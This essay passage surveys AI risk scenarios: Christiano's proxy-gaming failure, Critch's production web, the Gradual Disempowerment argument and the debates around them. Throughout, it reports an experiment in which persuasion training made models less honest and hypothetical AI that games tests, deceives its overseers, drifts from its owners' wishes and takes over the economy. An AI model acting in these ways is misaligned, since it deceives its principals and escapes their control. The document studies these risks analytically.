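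Easily measured goals are already easier to pursue than other goals, and Christiano expects machine learning to widen this gap because it can search through enormous numbers of options for whatever scores best. Profit at first roughly reflects what a company does for its customers, but it would come to depend on manipulating them and capturing regulators. Police forces would improve their figures by hiding failures and suppressing complaints. For a while people would notice and choose better measures. Eventually the system would become too complex for unaided human reasoning, and people would hand the job of fixing it to software that learns by trial and error to score well on yet another measure. Competition makes this harder to avoid, because a state that slowed down would fall behind economically and militarily.

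As on Pigou's roads, the measure tracks what people want only up to a point. Anyone can time a journey, but in Christiano's scenario people can no longer tell how far the measure differs from what they want. Unlike Alexander, Christiano attaches a condition to his scenario, which he says may happen if researchers fail to solve *intent alignment*, the problem of building AI that tries to do what its user or operator wants. *Critiquing "What failure looks like"* questions whether the outcome is likely enough to worry about, but does not treat any of its objections as decisive. The outcome depends largely on whether people can correct a measure as fast as software learns to exploit it.

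El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested a small version of this with two open-weight language models, Qwen and Llama, which wrote sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, a model wrote two messages, and a simulated audience of 20 characters chose between them. The researchers then trained the model on the winning messages, and one of their two training methods also taught it to predict the audience's comments. In 925 comparisons, human participants chose the trained Llama's sales pitch over the original's 56% of the time, so the training had made its pitches somewhat more persuasive.

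It also made the models less honest in most cases, even though they were instructed to stay truthful. A separate model checked their messages for five kinds of harmful content, such as false claims about a product, and found more after training in nine of the ten combinations of model and harm. The rates were mostly low. Disinformation in Qwen's social media posts rose from 1.7% to as much as 4.8%, while in Llama's it fell from 7.8% to as little as 5.5%.

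El and Zou found a strong positive correlation between success and harmful content in eight of ten cases. In one exception, Qwen's rate of misleading sales pitches rose by more than half, to 1.4%, but its pitches hardly became more successful. The results support the claim that training on a measured reward can make models less honest. They don't test Alexander's claim that competitors have to follow, because no model in the experiment had to copy a dishonest rival or leave the market.

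### Whoever carries out the steps

The AI researcher Andrew Critch gave the idea its most general form in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021). A *robust agent-agnostic process* is one that tends to play out no matter who carries out its steps. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because if something distracts one walker, the rest keep going and the straggler catches up. It is agent-agnostic because people move between the front and the back, and whoever is at the front chooses the way. Someone who wants to keep one member of the group away from the restaurant may find it easier to change the whole group's mind than that one person's.

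Critch suggests that any robust process probably has a *control loop*, feedback that corrects deviations from its course, as a thermostat corrects a room's temperature. Among the walkers, the control loop is each person's habit of catching up when they fall behind. In an economy, it is competitive pressure to produce. Faster and cheaper production methods replace slower and more expensive ones, which may come to include human labour. An observer therefore doesn't need to know which company will go first to predict that companies will automate a task, much as one doesn't need to know the drivers to predict that Pigou's narrow road will fill up.

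The rules under which people interact help determine which of these processes arise, so Critch treats preventing harmful ones as a problem of designing better rules. Such processes can also do good. Critch endorses Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield's proposal for market-like competition to find regulatory solutions to AI risks, which he sees as an attempt to set up a protective process of this kind.

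### The production web

Critch's main illustration is a story that ends with human extinction. It begins when competing technology companies sell software that analyses a firm's accounts and messages and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find that it can do nearly all of their work, including supervising staff. Companies that hold back from using it fall behind their competitors, so the software spreads through almost every industry.

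The most automated companies also close deals fastest, and they begin to trade with one another. Firms in materials, property, construction and utilities, along with manufacturers whose robots can build almost anything, form a *production web* that needs no outside input. One of them develops software that can do engineering, including improving the management software. Within a few years, most of these companies have replaced all their human workers with machines, giving generous payments to those who leave.

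For a time people do well, because the web sells them many goods at very low prices. The companies then switch to digital currencies because human-run banks are too slow, which leaves auditors without a paper trail. Even board members can't tell whether the companies still serve humanity or merely appease it. Lawyers struggle to show any harm, because competition law mainly protects consumer welfare and consumers are getting bargains. When people finally agree that the companies' objectives conflict with human survival, they depend on the web too heavily to stop it. The companies no longer need to please anybody, and they gradually use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

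Critch then retells the story with different participants doing different jobs. *TASRA* (2023), a classification of large-scale risks from AI that Critch wrote with the computer scientist Stuart Russell, gives a revised version.

| Version | What companies automate first | How the web escapes control | Ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management first | Managers' work | Auditors lose the paper trail | Extinction |
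| Engineering first | Programmers' work | Governments fail to regulate, as before | Extinction |
| Banks adapt | Managers' work | Banks automate too, and countries relax their rules to attract business | Extinction |
| Fast version | Deal-making | Free houses and friendly news coverage weaken opposition | Extinction |
| 2023 revision | Managers' work | Auditors can't follow the records, and people depend on the web | Hardship after a shutdown at best, extinction at worst |

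In the fast version, software organizations that make deals on their own are doing business with almost every major company within 150 days. Early in the second year, they begin covering the Earth with factories that build more factories.

The retellings illustrate agent-agnosticism, but they are weak evidence for it because Critch wrote every version and chose to give the first four the same ending. They persuade because readers sense that competition would fill any gap a participant left. Critch makes a similar point about war. In one story, two countries connect automatic retaliation to systems that detect attacks, and a false alarm kills everyone. In another, human officers stand between the detectors and the weapons, but they have orders to retaliate, and the result is the same. Both stories involve the same policy of deterring large threats with large threats.

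### Two explanations of one disaster

According to Critch, if the production web came about, people could explain the disaster in two ways. In an agent-focused account, the cause would be the combined behaviour of many parties, each of which played a significant part though none was mainly responsible. In an agent-agnostic account, the cause would be competitive pressure, which produced processes that excluded people first from control and then from existence. He considers the accounts compatible, like a chemist's and a biologist's descriptions of the same body.

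The two views lead to different remedies, however. Someone who thinks in terms of agents would try to give every agent a strong preference against marginalizing or killing people, while someone who thinks in terms of the process would reduce competitive pressure to a tolerable level and introduce more cooperative ways of interacting. Critch considers both valuable and arguably necessary.

If scruples are expensive, working on the agents would require reaching almost all of them, because a few companies without scruples could take customers from the rest. A rule that changes the process can bind companies whatever they want, but somebody has to know which rule to make. Critch acknowledges that nobody has yet worked out what level of pressure would be tolerable in any given industry, or what the people involved would need to see before they accepted a new arrangement as more cooperative.

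### Are markets or firms agents?

Critch declines to call a process that stays on course despite interference an agent, because he expects the word to cause more confusion than it is worth. For readers who want to use it anyway, he offers an informal definition with two conditions. The boundary of the process must cut across the boundaries of the agents it runs on, and the process must tend to keep working when someone interferes with one of them. The walkers seem to qualify, since each walker's following of the group is part of the process while the rest of their life is not. Pigou's drivers arguably qualify too. A definition broad enough to include a traffic jam doesn't help much in predicting what an economy will do, which supports his decision not to use the word.

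Other writers use the language of agency more freely. Alexander wrote in the 2014 essay that picturing the system as an agent makes clear how far it is from being one. He was more literal about companies. In *Ascended Economy?* he expected fully automated corporations to reach a point where "we might as well think of them as superintelligent AIs". Christiano, in the second part of his essay, lists growth-obsessed companies alongside organisms and corrupt bureaucrats as patterns that try to expand their own influence. He adds that the reasoning behind such a pattern could run inside a single computer or be spread across an economy of interacting agents.

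Anticipation separates these cases better than robustness does. A control loop responds to a disturbance after it has happened, while an agent can prepare for one that hasn't. Christiano worries about AI systems that behave well during a test because passing it will bring them influence later. Competitive pressure can't plan in that way, but a firm can, through a board that adopts plans, signs contracts and hires lobbyists. Critch and Russell observe that people built the fossil fuel industry and now find it very hard to shut down or even regulate, because oil companies in many jurisdictions have interfered with regulation. The companies themselves did this, rather than the competition among them.

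If an agent has to be a single party with goals, firms often qualify and markets usually don't. A government can negotiate with an oil company or sue it, but it can change a market only by changing the rules or the circumstances of those who trade in it. An economy that developed the kind of distributed planning Christiano describes would be an exception, but he doesn't explain how ordinary trade would produce such planning.

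### Which steps follow from competition

Critch and Russell summarize the production web in four steps:

1. AI spreads because it is useful to the people who use it.
2. Competition leads companies to hand over control, since automation makes them faster and fast companies prefer to deal with each other.
3. People can't agree on when to slow down or stop.
4. Once the automated companies can supply one another, neither production nor consumption gives them a reason to protect human well-being.

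The spread of AI and the handover of control require fierce competition but no hidden flaw in anyone's objectives. One reviewer of Critch's essay, who has had everyone they mentored on alignment study it, objects that nearly all its scenarios assume that much of the economy always makes the most efficient change. Large firms can stay inefficient for a long time, and customers may turn against a company that replaces its staff. Such friction would delay the handover, but would prevent it only if the slower firms could survive indefinitely, for instance because they faced no serious rival.

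The failure to agree is a failure of government as much as of markets. In the version where banks adapt, countries with strict rules either relax them or lose importance, so competition among states has the same effect as competition among firms. This makes the failure plausible but not certain, because regulation can work against gradual harms. Critch and Russell point out that regulators keep small amounts of lead out of food, although the harm builds up too slowly for a diner to notice in a single meal.

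Competition alone does not explain the last step. A company that needs no human workers or suppliers can still have human owners. Competition forces it to keep its costs low but doesn't determine who gets the profit, and owners who receive it can spend it on food, land and clean water. The companies would stop serving anybody only if their objectives already differed from those of their owners. Critch assumes that they do. His companies' true objectives are "large and opaque networks of parameters", shaped by training on productive business practices. In the version by Critch and Russell, the software learns a mixture of profit, size, market share and social status by imitating human business leaders. Christiano objected that such systems are misaligned with their owners in the ordinary sense. Competition might cause the objectives to diverge if companies that neglect their owners grow faster,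 but that is a separate claim about natural selection among AI systems.

Part of the ending could happen without any drift. Imagine a thousand automated companies, each perfectly obedient to its own group of owners. Every company can earn its owners $10 million by using up water worth $50 million, and the thousand groups share that loss equally. Each company's decision costs its own owners only $50,000, so an obedient company goes ahead. When all of them do, each group gains $10 million and loses $50 million.

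This is Pigou's externality again, and a charge of $50 million for that much water would stop it. All the owners would be better off with the charge, so they would have reason to support it, and their companies would either pay it or leave the water alone. If the companies' objectives had drifted, the owners might want the same charge but no longer be able to enforce it.

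## Gradual disempowerment: institutions serve people while they need them

The owners of a thousand obedient companies could agree to charge for water, as long as they had the power to enforce the charge. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose such power gradually, without a sudden leap in AI capabilities or a plot by AI systems to seize it. In their view, economies, states and cultures have served people fairly well because none of them could function without people. If machines outcompete people in almost every role, these systems can keep growing whether or not people thrive.

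Kulveit and colleagues think the loss could be permanent. It might even end in human extinction, because keeping everyone fed and housed takes a large amount of the world's resources.

### The six claims

The argument has six parts:

1. Large societal systems such as economies and governments are "fairly aligned" today, meaning that they broadly produce what people want. Nothing guarantees that this will last.
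2. People keep the systems that way explicitly, through acts such as voting and buying, and implicitly, because the systems rely on human labour and thought.
3. If the systems come to rely less on people, both kinds of influence weaken, and the outcomes may drift away from what people want.
4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
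5. The systems depend on one another, so misalignment in one can make it worse in the others.
6. If they drift together, people may become unable to command resources or influence outcomes, and eventually even to stay alive.

The fourth claim resembles Christiano's worry about software that keeps getting better at raising a measure. David Krueger, one of the six coauthors, has since put it more strongly. A comment under *ten different ways of thinking about gradual disempowerment* quotes him as calling the present world "highly dysfunctional", full of corruption and failures to coordinate, and expecting AI to make this worse. That is hard to reconcile with the first claim, unless "fairly aligned" means only that most people can live tolerable lives. The argument depends most on the third claim, because without it nothing would start the drift.

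### Explicit and implicit steering

A strike shows how the two kinds of influence are connected. Dockworkers who walk out are using explicit influence, but the walkout hurts the port only because it can't unload ships without them. If the port installs automatic cranes, the dockworkers can still strike, but a strike will put much less pressure on the port.

People often steer institutions implicitly, without demanding anything. An employer that depends on skilled staff has a reason to care about schools, and a government that relies on income tax has a reason to help people earn. Kulveit and colleagues say this influence is easy to overlook because no one has seen a society without it.

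Institutions' dependence on people has never guaranteed good treatment. Institutions that depended entirely on human work have seized property, revoked rights and carried out genocides. According to Kulveit and colleagues, this dependence left people some influence even then, and caused systems that failed to meet basic human needs to collapse eventually. Automation could remove this limit on how badly institutions treat people. Another coauthor, the computer scientist David Duvenaud, told the interviewer Rob Wiblin in August 2025 that "Life can only get so bad when you're needed."

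Many countries treat pensioners well although they no longer work, which suggests that votes, savings and family ties can protect people whose labour nobody needs. But pensioners live among workers who expect to retire one day and want the system to last, so their example doesn't show what would happen if almost nobody worked.

### Why firms would replace people

*Gradual Disempowerment* puts consumer spending at nearly 70% of output in the United States and labour income at about 60%. These figures can't be added together, because the first divides output by what it is used for and the second divides the same output by who earns it. Firms pay people to work, people spend most of their pay, and firms compete to make what people will buy. People steer the economy explicitly through their purchases and implicitly through their work.

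If wages shrink, workers have less to spend, and firms have more reason to serve other customers, such as governments, other firms and the owners of capital. Earlier machines also displaced workers, but those workers could often move to tasks that required more thinking. An AI that can think as well as they do may be able to do those tasks too.

Kulveit and colleagues give four incentives for firms to make the change. The first is the competitive pressure behind Critch's production web. The second is that AI is easier to scale up. It takes years to train an accountant, while another copy of a program needs only the computing power to run it. The third is regulation, since employers have to pay payroll taxes and obey wage and safety rules that have few equivalents for software.

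The last incentive comes from expectations. If students expect AI to take over translation, fewer will train as translators, and firms will spend less on training them. The resulting shortage of good translators gives firms another reason to use AI. This could happen even if AI turns out to be worse at translation than expected.

The four differ in how easily people could remove them. Governments wrote the rules that make human labour more expensive, so they can change those rules. They have much less control over the cost of copying software. Any country that holds its firms back from automating also has to consider competitors abroad. This is the failure to agree that Critch and Russell described.

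### Relative and absolute disempowerment

In *relative disempowerment*, people's share of wealth and influence falls, even if they are getting richer. In *absolute disempowerment*, they can no longer secure what they need. Duvenaud expects relative disempowerment to feel pleasant, because most goods and services would become cheaper and better, and people might spend a long time in luxury apartments while a machine economy grew around them. The danger comes later, when that economy has doubled in size so many times that something basic, perhaps land or energy, becomes scarce.

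Suppose people and automated companies bid each year for the use of 100 plots of land. The companies spend a tenth of their income on land and reinvest the rest. Each time the whole economy grows tenfold, people's income only doubles. Income is measured in manufactured goods, so people can then afford twice as many of them.

| People's income | Companies' income | People's share of income | Plots people get if they spend a tenth of their income on land | Plots people get if they spend everything on land |
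|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 10 | 90% | 90 | 99 |
| 180 | 820 | 18% | 18 | 69 |
| 360 | 9,640 | 3.6% | 3.6 | 27 |
| 720 | 99,280 | 0.7% | 0.7 | 7 |

Suppose people need 10 plots to grow their food. In the second row, they are twice as rich as before and have plenty of land, although they now receive less than a fifth of all income. In the third, they can still eat, but they must spend about 30% of their income on land instead of 10%. In the fourth, their income could buy eight times as many manufactured goods as at the start, but even all of it wouldn't buy enough land to feed them.

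The result assumes that companies bid up the price of land faster than better farming reduces the amount people need, which may not be true. It also assumes that people don't own their plots. Owners don't have to outbid anyone, and a rising price makes them richer, but ownership protects them only while others respect it. Duvenaud imagines a commune of 10 or 100 people living comfortably on an acre. The government or the rest of the economy comes to regard this way of life as decadent, because the same acre and energy could support millions of simulated beings that seem more deserving.

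Duvenaud calls this one of the "fuzzier" parts of the story and concedes that people might keep collecting a small rent forever. He compares them to the English aristocracy, which owned the land and had the political connections before the Industrial Revolution, yet mostly missed out on the new wealth. The comparison is imperfect, since those families owned fields and the new wealth came from factories. People who owned shares in the automated companies would be better placed, at least at first.

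### Culture and the state

The argument about culture has the same form as the one about the economy. Until now, a song, custom or ideology could spread only through people, so one that ruined everyone who adopted it had trouble lasting. AI systems can now write, recommend and respond to one another's work. Duvenaud worries that ideas could spread from machine to machine and drift in directions that harm people. Kulveit and colleagues also include companionship among the roles in which machines could replace people. Someone whose closest companion is a program may have less contact with people who could notice a problem and help do something about it.

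Duvenaud argues that liberal democracy spread because countries that educated their citizens and gave them political power built stronger armies and more productive economies. If so, a government that can fight and produce without its citizens has less reason to listen to them. Kulveit and colleagues similarly argue that a state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits has little incentive to represent the people who used to fund it. History offers some support, since democracy and industry grew at roughly the same time. But the timing alone doesn't show whether democracy spread because states needed workers and soldiers or because of other causes, such as the spread of literacy or liberal ideas.

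Elections might continue throughout. Duvenaud expects politicians to rely on AI advisers and, for a while, to represent voters better as a result. Voters who fear for their jobs would elect candidates who promise to keep humans in charge, but those candidates couldn't slow automation without letting their country fall behind others.

Duvenaud also expects governments to restrict protest. Most people today have jobs to go to and can't block roads all day. If 30% or 40% of the population had nothing but free time, he argues, a state that allowed as much disruption as now might collapse. The state would also no longer need people to move about freely for work. Wiblin pointed out a tension, that people would lose their freedom because they had become such effective activists, and Duvenaud agreed that this was what he meant. His prediction requires protesters to be strong enough to frighten a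 government but too weak to win lasting concessions. He relies on competition between states to explain why they would lose, since a government that kept its citizens' old rights could be at a disadvantage against one that did not.

Living on public payments could also divide citizens. People who create their own wealth can succeed without making others poorer, but if everyone lives on a fixed fund, a bigger payment for one group means a smaller one for the rest, and the government has to decide whose way of life deserves support. Duvenaud acknowledges that citizens would still share an interest in making the fund larger.

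### How a loss in one system weakens the others

The natural reply to each part of the argument relies on another system that, according to the argument, will weaken at the same time. If people lose their wages, redistributing the profits depends on governments. If governments stop listening, forcing them to listen depends on public opinion. If harmful ideas spread, countering them depends on schools and laws.

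Suppose companies profit from replacing workers and spend some of the money on lobbying and advertising. Looser rules and a friendlier public let them replace more workers, which gives them more to spend the next year. The workers have less money for campaigns of their own and can no longer threaten to strike. The state collects a growing part of its revenue from the companies and becomes reluctant to restrain them. Kulveit and colleagues cite the tobacco industry as an example of economic power being used to influence politics and culture.

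The tobacco case also shows that the loop can break. Many governments eventually taxed cigarettes heavily and restricted their advertising, despite the industry's money. Voters, doctors and courts pushed them to act, and their revenue didn't depend mainly on tobacco. Because the systems affect each other, a state that still answers to its citizens can strengthen their position in the economy before they lose it. Duvenaud therefore advises improving institutions and forecasting before it becomes obvious that people have little left to offer.

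### How this differs from market failure

| | Market failure | Gradual disempowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Efficiency, with people's wants and wealth taken as given | People's ability to influence what institutions do |
| Cause | A missing price, hidden information or market power | A falling need for human work and thought |
| Possible in an efficient market | No | Yes |
| Course over time | The gap can stay the same for ever | People's influence shrinks as automation spreads |
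| Who could correct it | A government outside the market | A government that also needs people less |
| Remedy | Taxes, disclosure rules, competition law | None established |

A market failure prevents the economy from maximizing the weighted sum of people's utilities in Negishi's theorem. Under gradual disempowerment, the market can still maximize that sum while people's weights shrink. Suppose the buyer with 9 coins in the bread example loses her job and has 1, while the other buyer's income rises from 1 coin to 9. The market then reverses the allocation and she gets one loaf instead of nine, though both allocations are Pareto efficient.

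Economists would call this a problem of distribution, which the Second Welfare Theorem leaves to the government. *Gradual Disempowerment* adds a reason to doubt that the government will solve it. Economists usually treat the government's willingness to help as determined outside the market. Kulveit and colleagues argue that it depends partly on what citizens earn, produce and pay in taxes, so it declines as their wages fall.

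Whether a disempowering market is still efficient depends on whose wants count. If the automated companies in the land example belong to a few very rich people who want them to grow, the fourth row is efficient in the ordinary sense, even though everyone else goes hungry. If the companies serve no one whose welfare matters, the land they use is wasted, and taking some of it back would help people without harming anyone whose welfare matters. The first case is a concentration of power among people. Tom Davidson acknowledges that risk in *thoughts on gradual disempowerment* but sees little reason to expect that all humans would lose out unless AI systems were misaligned.

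The boundary between the two ideas isn't sharp. When one firm replaces its staff, it slightly reduces the bargaining power of workers everywhere without paying for it. An economist could call that an externality, and Perrier's version of the First Welfare Theorem, which treats rights that protect autonomy as goods, can accommodate it. Enforcement is again the difficulty, because a charge for lost influence would have to come from a government that people can still influence.

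### Since the first version

A later version, *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, appeared at the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning and kept the central argument. Readers wanted to know what could be done about gradual disempowerment. In *Gradual Disempowerment: Concrete Research Projects* (2025), coauthor Raymond Douglas acknowledged that the original paper was mostly about how things might go wrong, and listed projects for others to take up while more formal work was under way.

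Krueger's post added other ways to picture the process, which Clark (2026) summarizes in *Import AI 453* as ranging from a continuation of capitalism to the evolution of a species that succeeds humanity. These pictures suggest different remedies, since people can reform capitalism but might have to prevent a successor species from arising. Clark concluded that people could align powerful AI with their preferences and still end up worse off if they deployed it within the wrong system.

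*Who's in Charge?* (2026) connects the argument to how people use chatbots today. It distinguishes *situational* disempowerment, which can occur in a particular use of AI, from the more permanent and pervasive kind that Kulveit and colleagues fear. The first could lead to the second through competition. Suppose teams of people and AI work faster than people alone, but their work reflects human values less faithfully. If these teams win most of the business, more and more important work will depart from those values, even though people take part in all of it. Counting how many people still have jobs would therefore not be enough to detect disempowerment.

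By October 2026 the idea had reached the general press. CBS News, in *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of may be the hardest to stop*, reported that researchers want preparations to begin now, and one of them called it "a civilization-scale problem." Duvenaud had told Wiblin there was a 70–80% chance that much of what humanity values will be destroyed by 2100, though that figure covers more than gradual disempowerment. He thinks people will most likely lose some of their influence gradually, then lose the rest to a misaligned AI or a faster takeover. In his view, research on sudden loss of control still gets far too little investment, and research on gradual loss gets even less relative to its importance, though progress on it is much harder.

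The argument is still largely untested. Duvenaud says the research is in its "beta" stage, and the original paper gives no probability or timetable. It also assumes that AI will keep improving. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, says they all assume uninterrupted technological progress.

Evidence from workplaces covers only the earliest steps of this scenario. *Researchers Warn AI Delegation Could Erode Human Influence* (EconoTimes, 2026) describes a study of more than 20 companies by a working group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Where these companies used AI, workers spent more time supervising automated systems and less time operating processes by hand, with no consistent change in the skills they needed. This is as consistent with people staying in charge of better tools as it is with the start of gradual disempowerment. Much depends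 on whether workers actually supervise the systems. The article also cites Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi, who argue that people repeatedly asked to approve an AI agent's actions may stop paying attention, and that long reliance on automation may erode the skills they need to supervise it.

Kulveit and colleagues propose measurements that could help tell these futures apart. The measurements would track AI's share of economic output, its part in major corporate decisions, how much culture it produces, and its use in policymaking and legal proceedings. They also discuss requiring human oversight and limiting AI's autonomy in some fields. Such limits would sacrifice some of AI's benefits, and firms could evade them by moving to countries without them. Kulveit and colleagues do not say how high any measure would have to rise before governments should act, and they state that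 nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

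## The reply that someone, or some AI, must be misaligned

In both gradual disempowerment and the production web, people lose out to a process that nobody directs. Critics reply that a disaster on this scale would have more familiar causes, so there is no need for a new category of risk. If automated firms spent their wealth on things their owners didn't want, they argue, the AI systems running them would be misaligned. If the firms served their owners while everyone else went hungry, a few people would hold too much power. And if the owners lost out as well, like the thousand groups whose companies use up the water, the cause would be an ordinary externality.

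### Where an aligned firm's wealth would go

Critch posted the production web story on 31 March 2021, in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, commented that the story's AI systems seemed misaligned in the usual sense, because they didn't pursue the goals of their own users and owners. Critch asked which decision showed this. Christiano, who had read the story the same way as Kosoy, asked in return where an aligned firm would use its resources against its shareholders' interests.

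Such a firm would automate and cut costs like any other, but it would put as much effort into keeping its shareholders alive as the firms in the story put into factories and electricity. Christiano thought Critch had simply described misaligned firms. Critch preferred "imperfectly aligned" but accepted "misaligned".

Firms that pay their owners might still lose to firms that reinvest everything. Christiano thought this would happen very slowly. Suppose the average investor saves 99% of their income and one investor saves only 95%. If the growth rate of a fortune is proportional to the fraction of income saved, this investor's fortune grows about 6,900-fold while the economy grows 10,000-fold. The investor's share of the economy therefore falls by less than a third, whereas Christiano estimated about half. People in the land example fared much worse because their income only doubled each time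 the economy grew tenfold.

Another commenter found a gap in Christiano's question. Managers usually try to raise the value of a company's shares, which can hurt its shareholders. Suppose an investor owns 1% of each of two rival companies, and the first gains $10 million by doing $30 million of damage to the second. The investor makes $100,000 on one holding and loses $300,000 on the other. Software instructed to raise the first company's share price would do this damage by following its instructions. The investor would prefer different instructions, but someone with 1% of the shares can rarely change them.

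### Drift that every board approves

Critch then described how a firm could drift away from what its owners want, with their permission. At first, the board meets regularly with its automated chief executive to correct its decisions. The meetings slow the firm down, so the board tells the software to act without meeting first. The software may warn that its decisions will match the board's wishes less closely, but the board tells it to go ahead. All the boards wish the others would stop doing this, but they never reach an agreement. Critch regarded the software as highly aligned, since it follows orders, and blamed the drift on the boards' failure to bargain.

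Christiano called the software misaligned. He considered an assistant that keeps its employer happy with each decision while drifting ever further from what the employer really wants a central example of what alignment research tries to prevent. Critch preferred to treat alignment as a matter of degree and warned that tiny shortfalls compound, since 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is practically zero. That calculation assumes nobody corrects the shortfalls along the way. Another participant suggested that the two really disagreed about how much work correction takes. On this view, if a small team could check the software in a couple of days, the software is only slightly misaligned, and competition explains why nobody checks it. If checking takes a large part of the effort that went into training the software, misalignment is the main problem.

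Critch also thought that groups with one simple goal coordinate more easily than groups with many, so the parts of each society devoted to production would cooperate well enough to overwhelm the societies they came from. Christiano answered that the firms in the story have no common goal, because each pursues its own profit. An American widget maker would do better by selling its methods to Chinese rivals than by giving them away, and selling them also benefits the United States. Critch replied that two monopolies could agree to charge each other less if both gained. That is true, but two governments could make the same kind of deal.

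The researcher Carl Shulman expected governments to step in. Only a few powers would need to agree, since the United States, its NATO allies and Japan produced over $40 trillion of a world economy of about $130 trillion, and China over $14 trillion. Aligned advisers would warn their leaders that everyone, including the leaders, would otherwise die. Shulman granted that the United States and China might still wreck the world by knowingly taking enormous risks. Critch estimated at least a 10% chance this century that competing societies would gradually give up control until humanity died out, compared with at most about a 3% chance that a single power would take over the world.

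One commenter described how a war could start without any disloyal AI. Each side's systems sincerely try to help but are bad at bargaining, so they persuade their leaders to commit to automatic retaliation, and a crisis then escalates faster than anyone can stop it. Shulman doubted that leaders would irreversibly hand over their weapons to such incompetent systems. In the exchange, this is the clearest case of a catastrophe in which AI tries to do what its users want, although incompetence is also a familiar cause.

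A week after Critch's post, Christiano published *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021), which he described as similar in many ways. Its machines look for plans that people will judge to be good in hindsight. A defence system, for example, lets invaders take a city as long as they help to maintain an illusion of security. Many machines contribute to the disaster, but Christiano could point to particular ones that act against their operators' obvious wishes. One reader concluded that both stories depend on poor alignment and poor coordination, and that fixing either problem would make the stories much less plausible.

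Christiano has the better argument about the production web as Critch wrote it, because the last step requires firms that have stopped serving their owners. But the story about the boards explains why people might knowingly keep using such software. Shulman agreed that competition is the main reason anyone would give badly aligned systems enough freedom to cause a catastrophe. Christiano thought intent alignment would prevent the production web, but that many other dangers from AI would remain.

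### Davidson's dilemma

Tom Davidson applied similar reasoning in 2025 in *thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, rough notes he wrote after a couple of days with the paper. He argues that the most convincing versions of gradual disempowerment either need misaligned AI or end with a few people holding power, neither of which would be a new kind of risk.

Davidson asked how the leaders of the United States and China and the heads of the main AI companies would lose control if researchers had solved alignment. These leaders would have truthful AI systems to warn them, and they would be few enough to make a deal. At worst, they could sit in a bunker while their AI systems competed, then come out and take charge of whatever those systems had won. Most people might still lose their influence, even without anyone plotting to seize power, if those at the top let markets and culture take their course,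 but the result would be a concentration of power. Davidson guessed that disempowerment of all humans despite aligned AI was about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

Davidson found one version more interesting, in which AI systems don't seek power but persistently fail to represent people. About 20 leading companies compete to sell these systems. Users get used to systems that flatter them and devote resources to pointless projects of their own, and they dismiss warnings from more truthful systems. Davidson doubted that this halfway state would last. He expected people to set millions of AI systems to work on alignment, each thinking over 100 times faster than a human. If those systems were aligned well enough to make progress, their successors would be better aligned still. If they sabotaged the work, the danger would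 be the familiar one of power-seeking AI. He allowed that the halfway state might last if people could fix the systems but chose not to.

### Aligned with whom?

Kulveit answered that the dilemma depends on what "aligned" means. Christiano said on the podcast AXRP (2021) that it means "your AI is trying to do what you want it to do". Kulveit thinks people could lose their influence even if AI roughly met this standard, did what its developers wanted and settled conflicts between their wishes tolerably well. He agrees that people would be safe if AI did what humanity as a whole would want after learning more and thinking longer. But if that is what "aligned" means, almost any AI that let humanity lose control would count as misaligned, so the first half of Davidson's dilemma would be true by definition. Christiano himself dislikes definitions that make it a tautology that alignment is enough.

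In a large organization, it is hard to say who the "you" in Christiano's definition is. Kulveit expects a government's AI systems to be aligned with the institution, even against the people nominally in charge. If the systems serve the American state as a whole, officials may end up approving decisions that none of them can really influence. If the systems serve the president personally, the republic has become a dictatorship, which Kulveit expects both the state and its citizens to fight. He compares the officials to the British king, in whose name the government does many things he doesn't decide.

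Davidson asked why officials wouldn't see this coming and change the systems' goals, and why systems aligned with the state wouldn't pursue its formal aim of protecting its people. Another commenter objected that British kings didn't lose their power quietly. Charles I was executed, James II was deposed, and later kings gave way partly because they knew what had happened to those who resisted. The example supports Kulveit's claim that a title can outlast its power, but not the idea that rulers would fail to notice the loss.

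Doing what people want also protects them less if something else shapes their wants. Kulveit argued that culture largely determines what consumers prefer, so whoever produces most of the culture can influence consumers without being rich. He gave the example of anonymous accounts, run by people in India and Pakistan with very little money, that affect what Elon Musk thinks. Davidson replied that humans would own the AI systems that produce culture and so would still control it. Someone answering on Kulveit's behalf asked why, in that case, people already produce clickbait. A company that competes for clicks can own perfectly obedient software and use it to make whatever attracts the most attention.

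Even on Kulveit's definition, Davidson remained much less worried about gradual disempowerment than about AI that seeks power. Another participant pointed out that AI that met the definition wouldn't be seeking power either, so the comparison doesn't show that gradual disempowerment is unlikely. Kulveit has identified cases that the dilemma leaves out, in which obedient systems serve an institution that no individual controls or satisfy wants that other systems have created. But he has not shown in detail how these systems would disempower the people at the top, who are best placed to notice and respond, so that part of Davidson's challenge remains unanswered.

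### AI as an extension of its user

One commenter on *Gradual Disempowerment* argued that *corrigible* AI would solve the problem directly, meaning AI that works as part of its user and not as a separate agent. It would be more like a pair of artificial legs than a team of servants carrying someone in a sedan chair. People would become more capable as their AI improved, so they would not hand over decisions to something separate from themselves. The commenter admitted that research on this kind of AI was still conceptual.

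One of the paper's authors replied that even fully aligned representatives for everyone might not be enough. Suppose several towns are in an arms race, and each has a brilliant AI diplomat. The diplomats might stop the race, or they might compete to commit themselves to threats before the others could, or reject a complicated agreement for fear of losing power under it later. The author was unsure which would happen and thought it depended on whether collective action problems get easier or harder when everybody gets smarter together.

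Pigou's drivers show why more capable users can remain stuck with a bad outcome. If each driver had an assistant that perfectly extended their will, it would choose the narrow road, just as the driver would, and the average journey would still take 60 minutes. The assistants could improve on this with a deal in which half the drivers take the wide road and each receives a payment worth 15 minutes from those on the narrow one. Counting the payments, every trip would then be equivalent to 45 minutes. But a driver who stayed out of the deal could use the narrow road for 30 minutes and pay nothing. The assistants could agree that the deal takes effect only if everyone signs, but then any driver could hold out for a bigger share of the gains.

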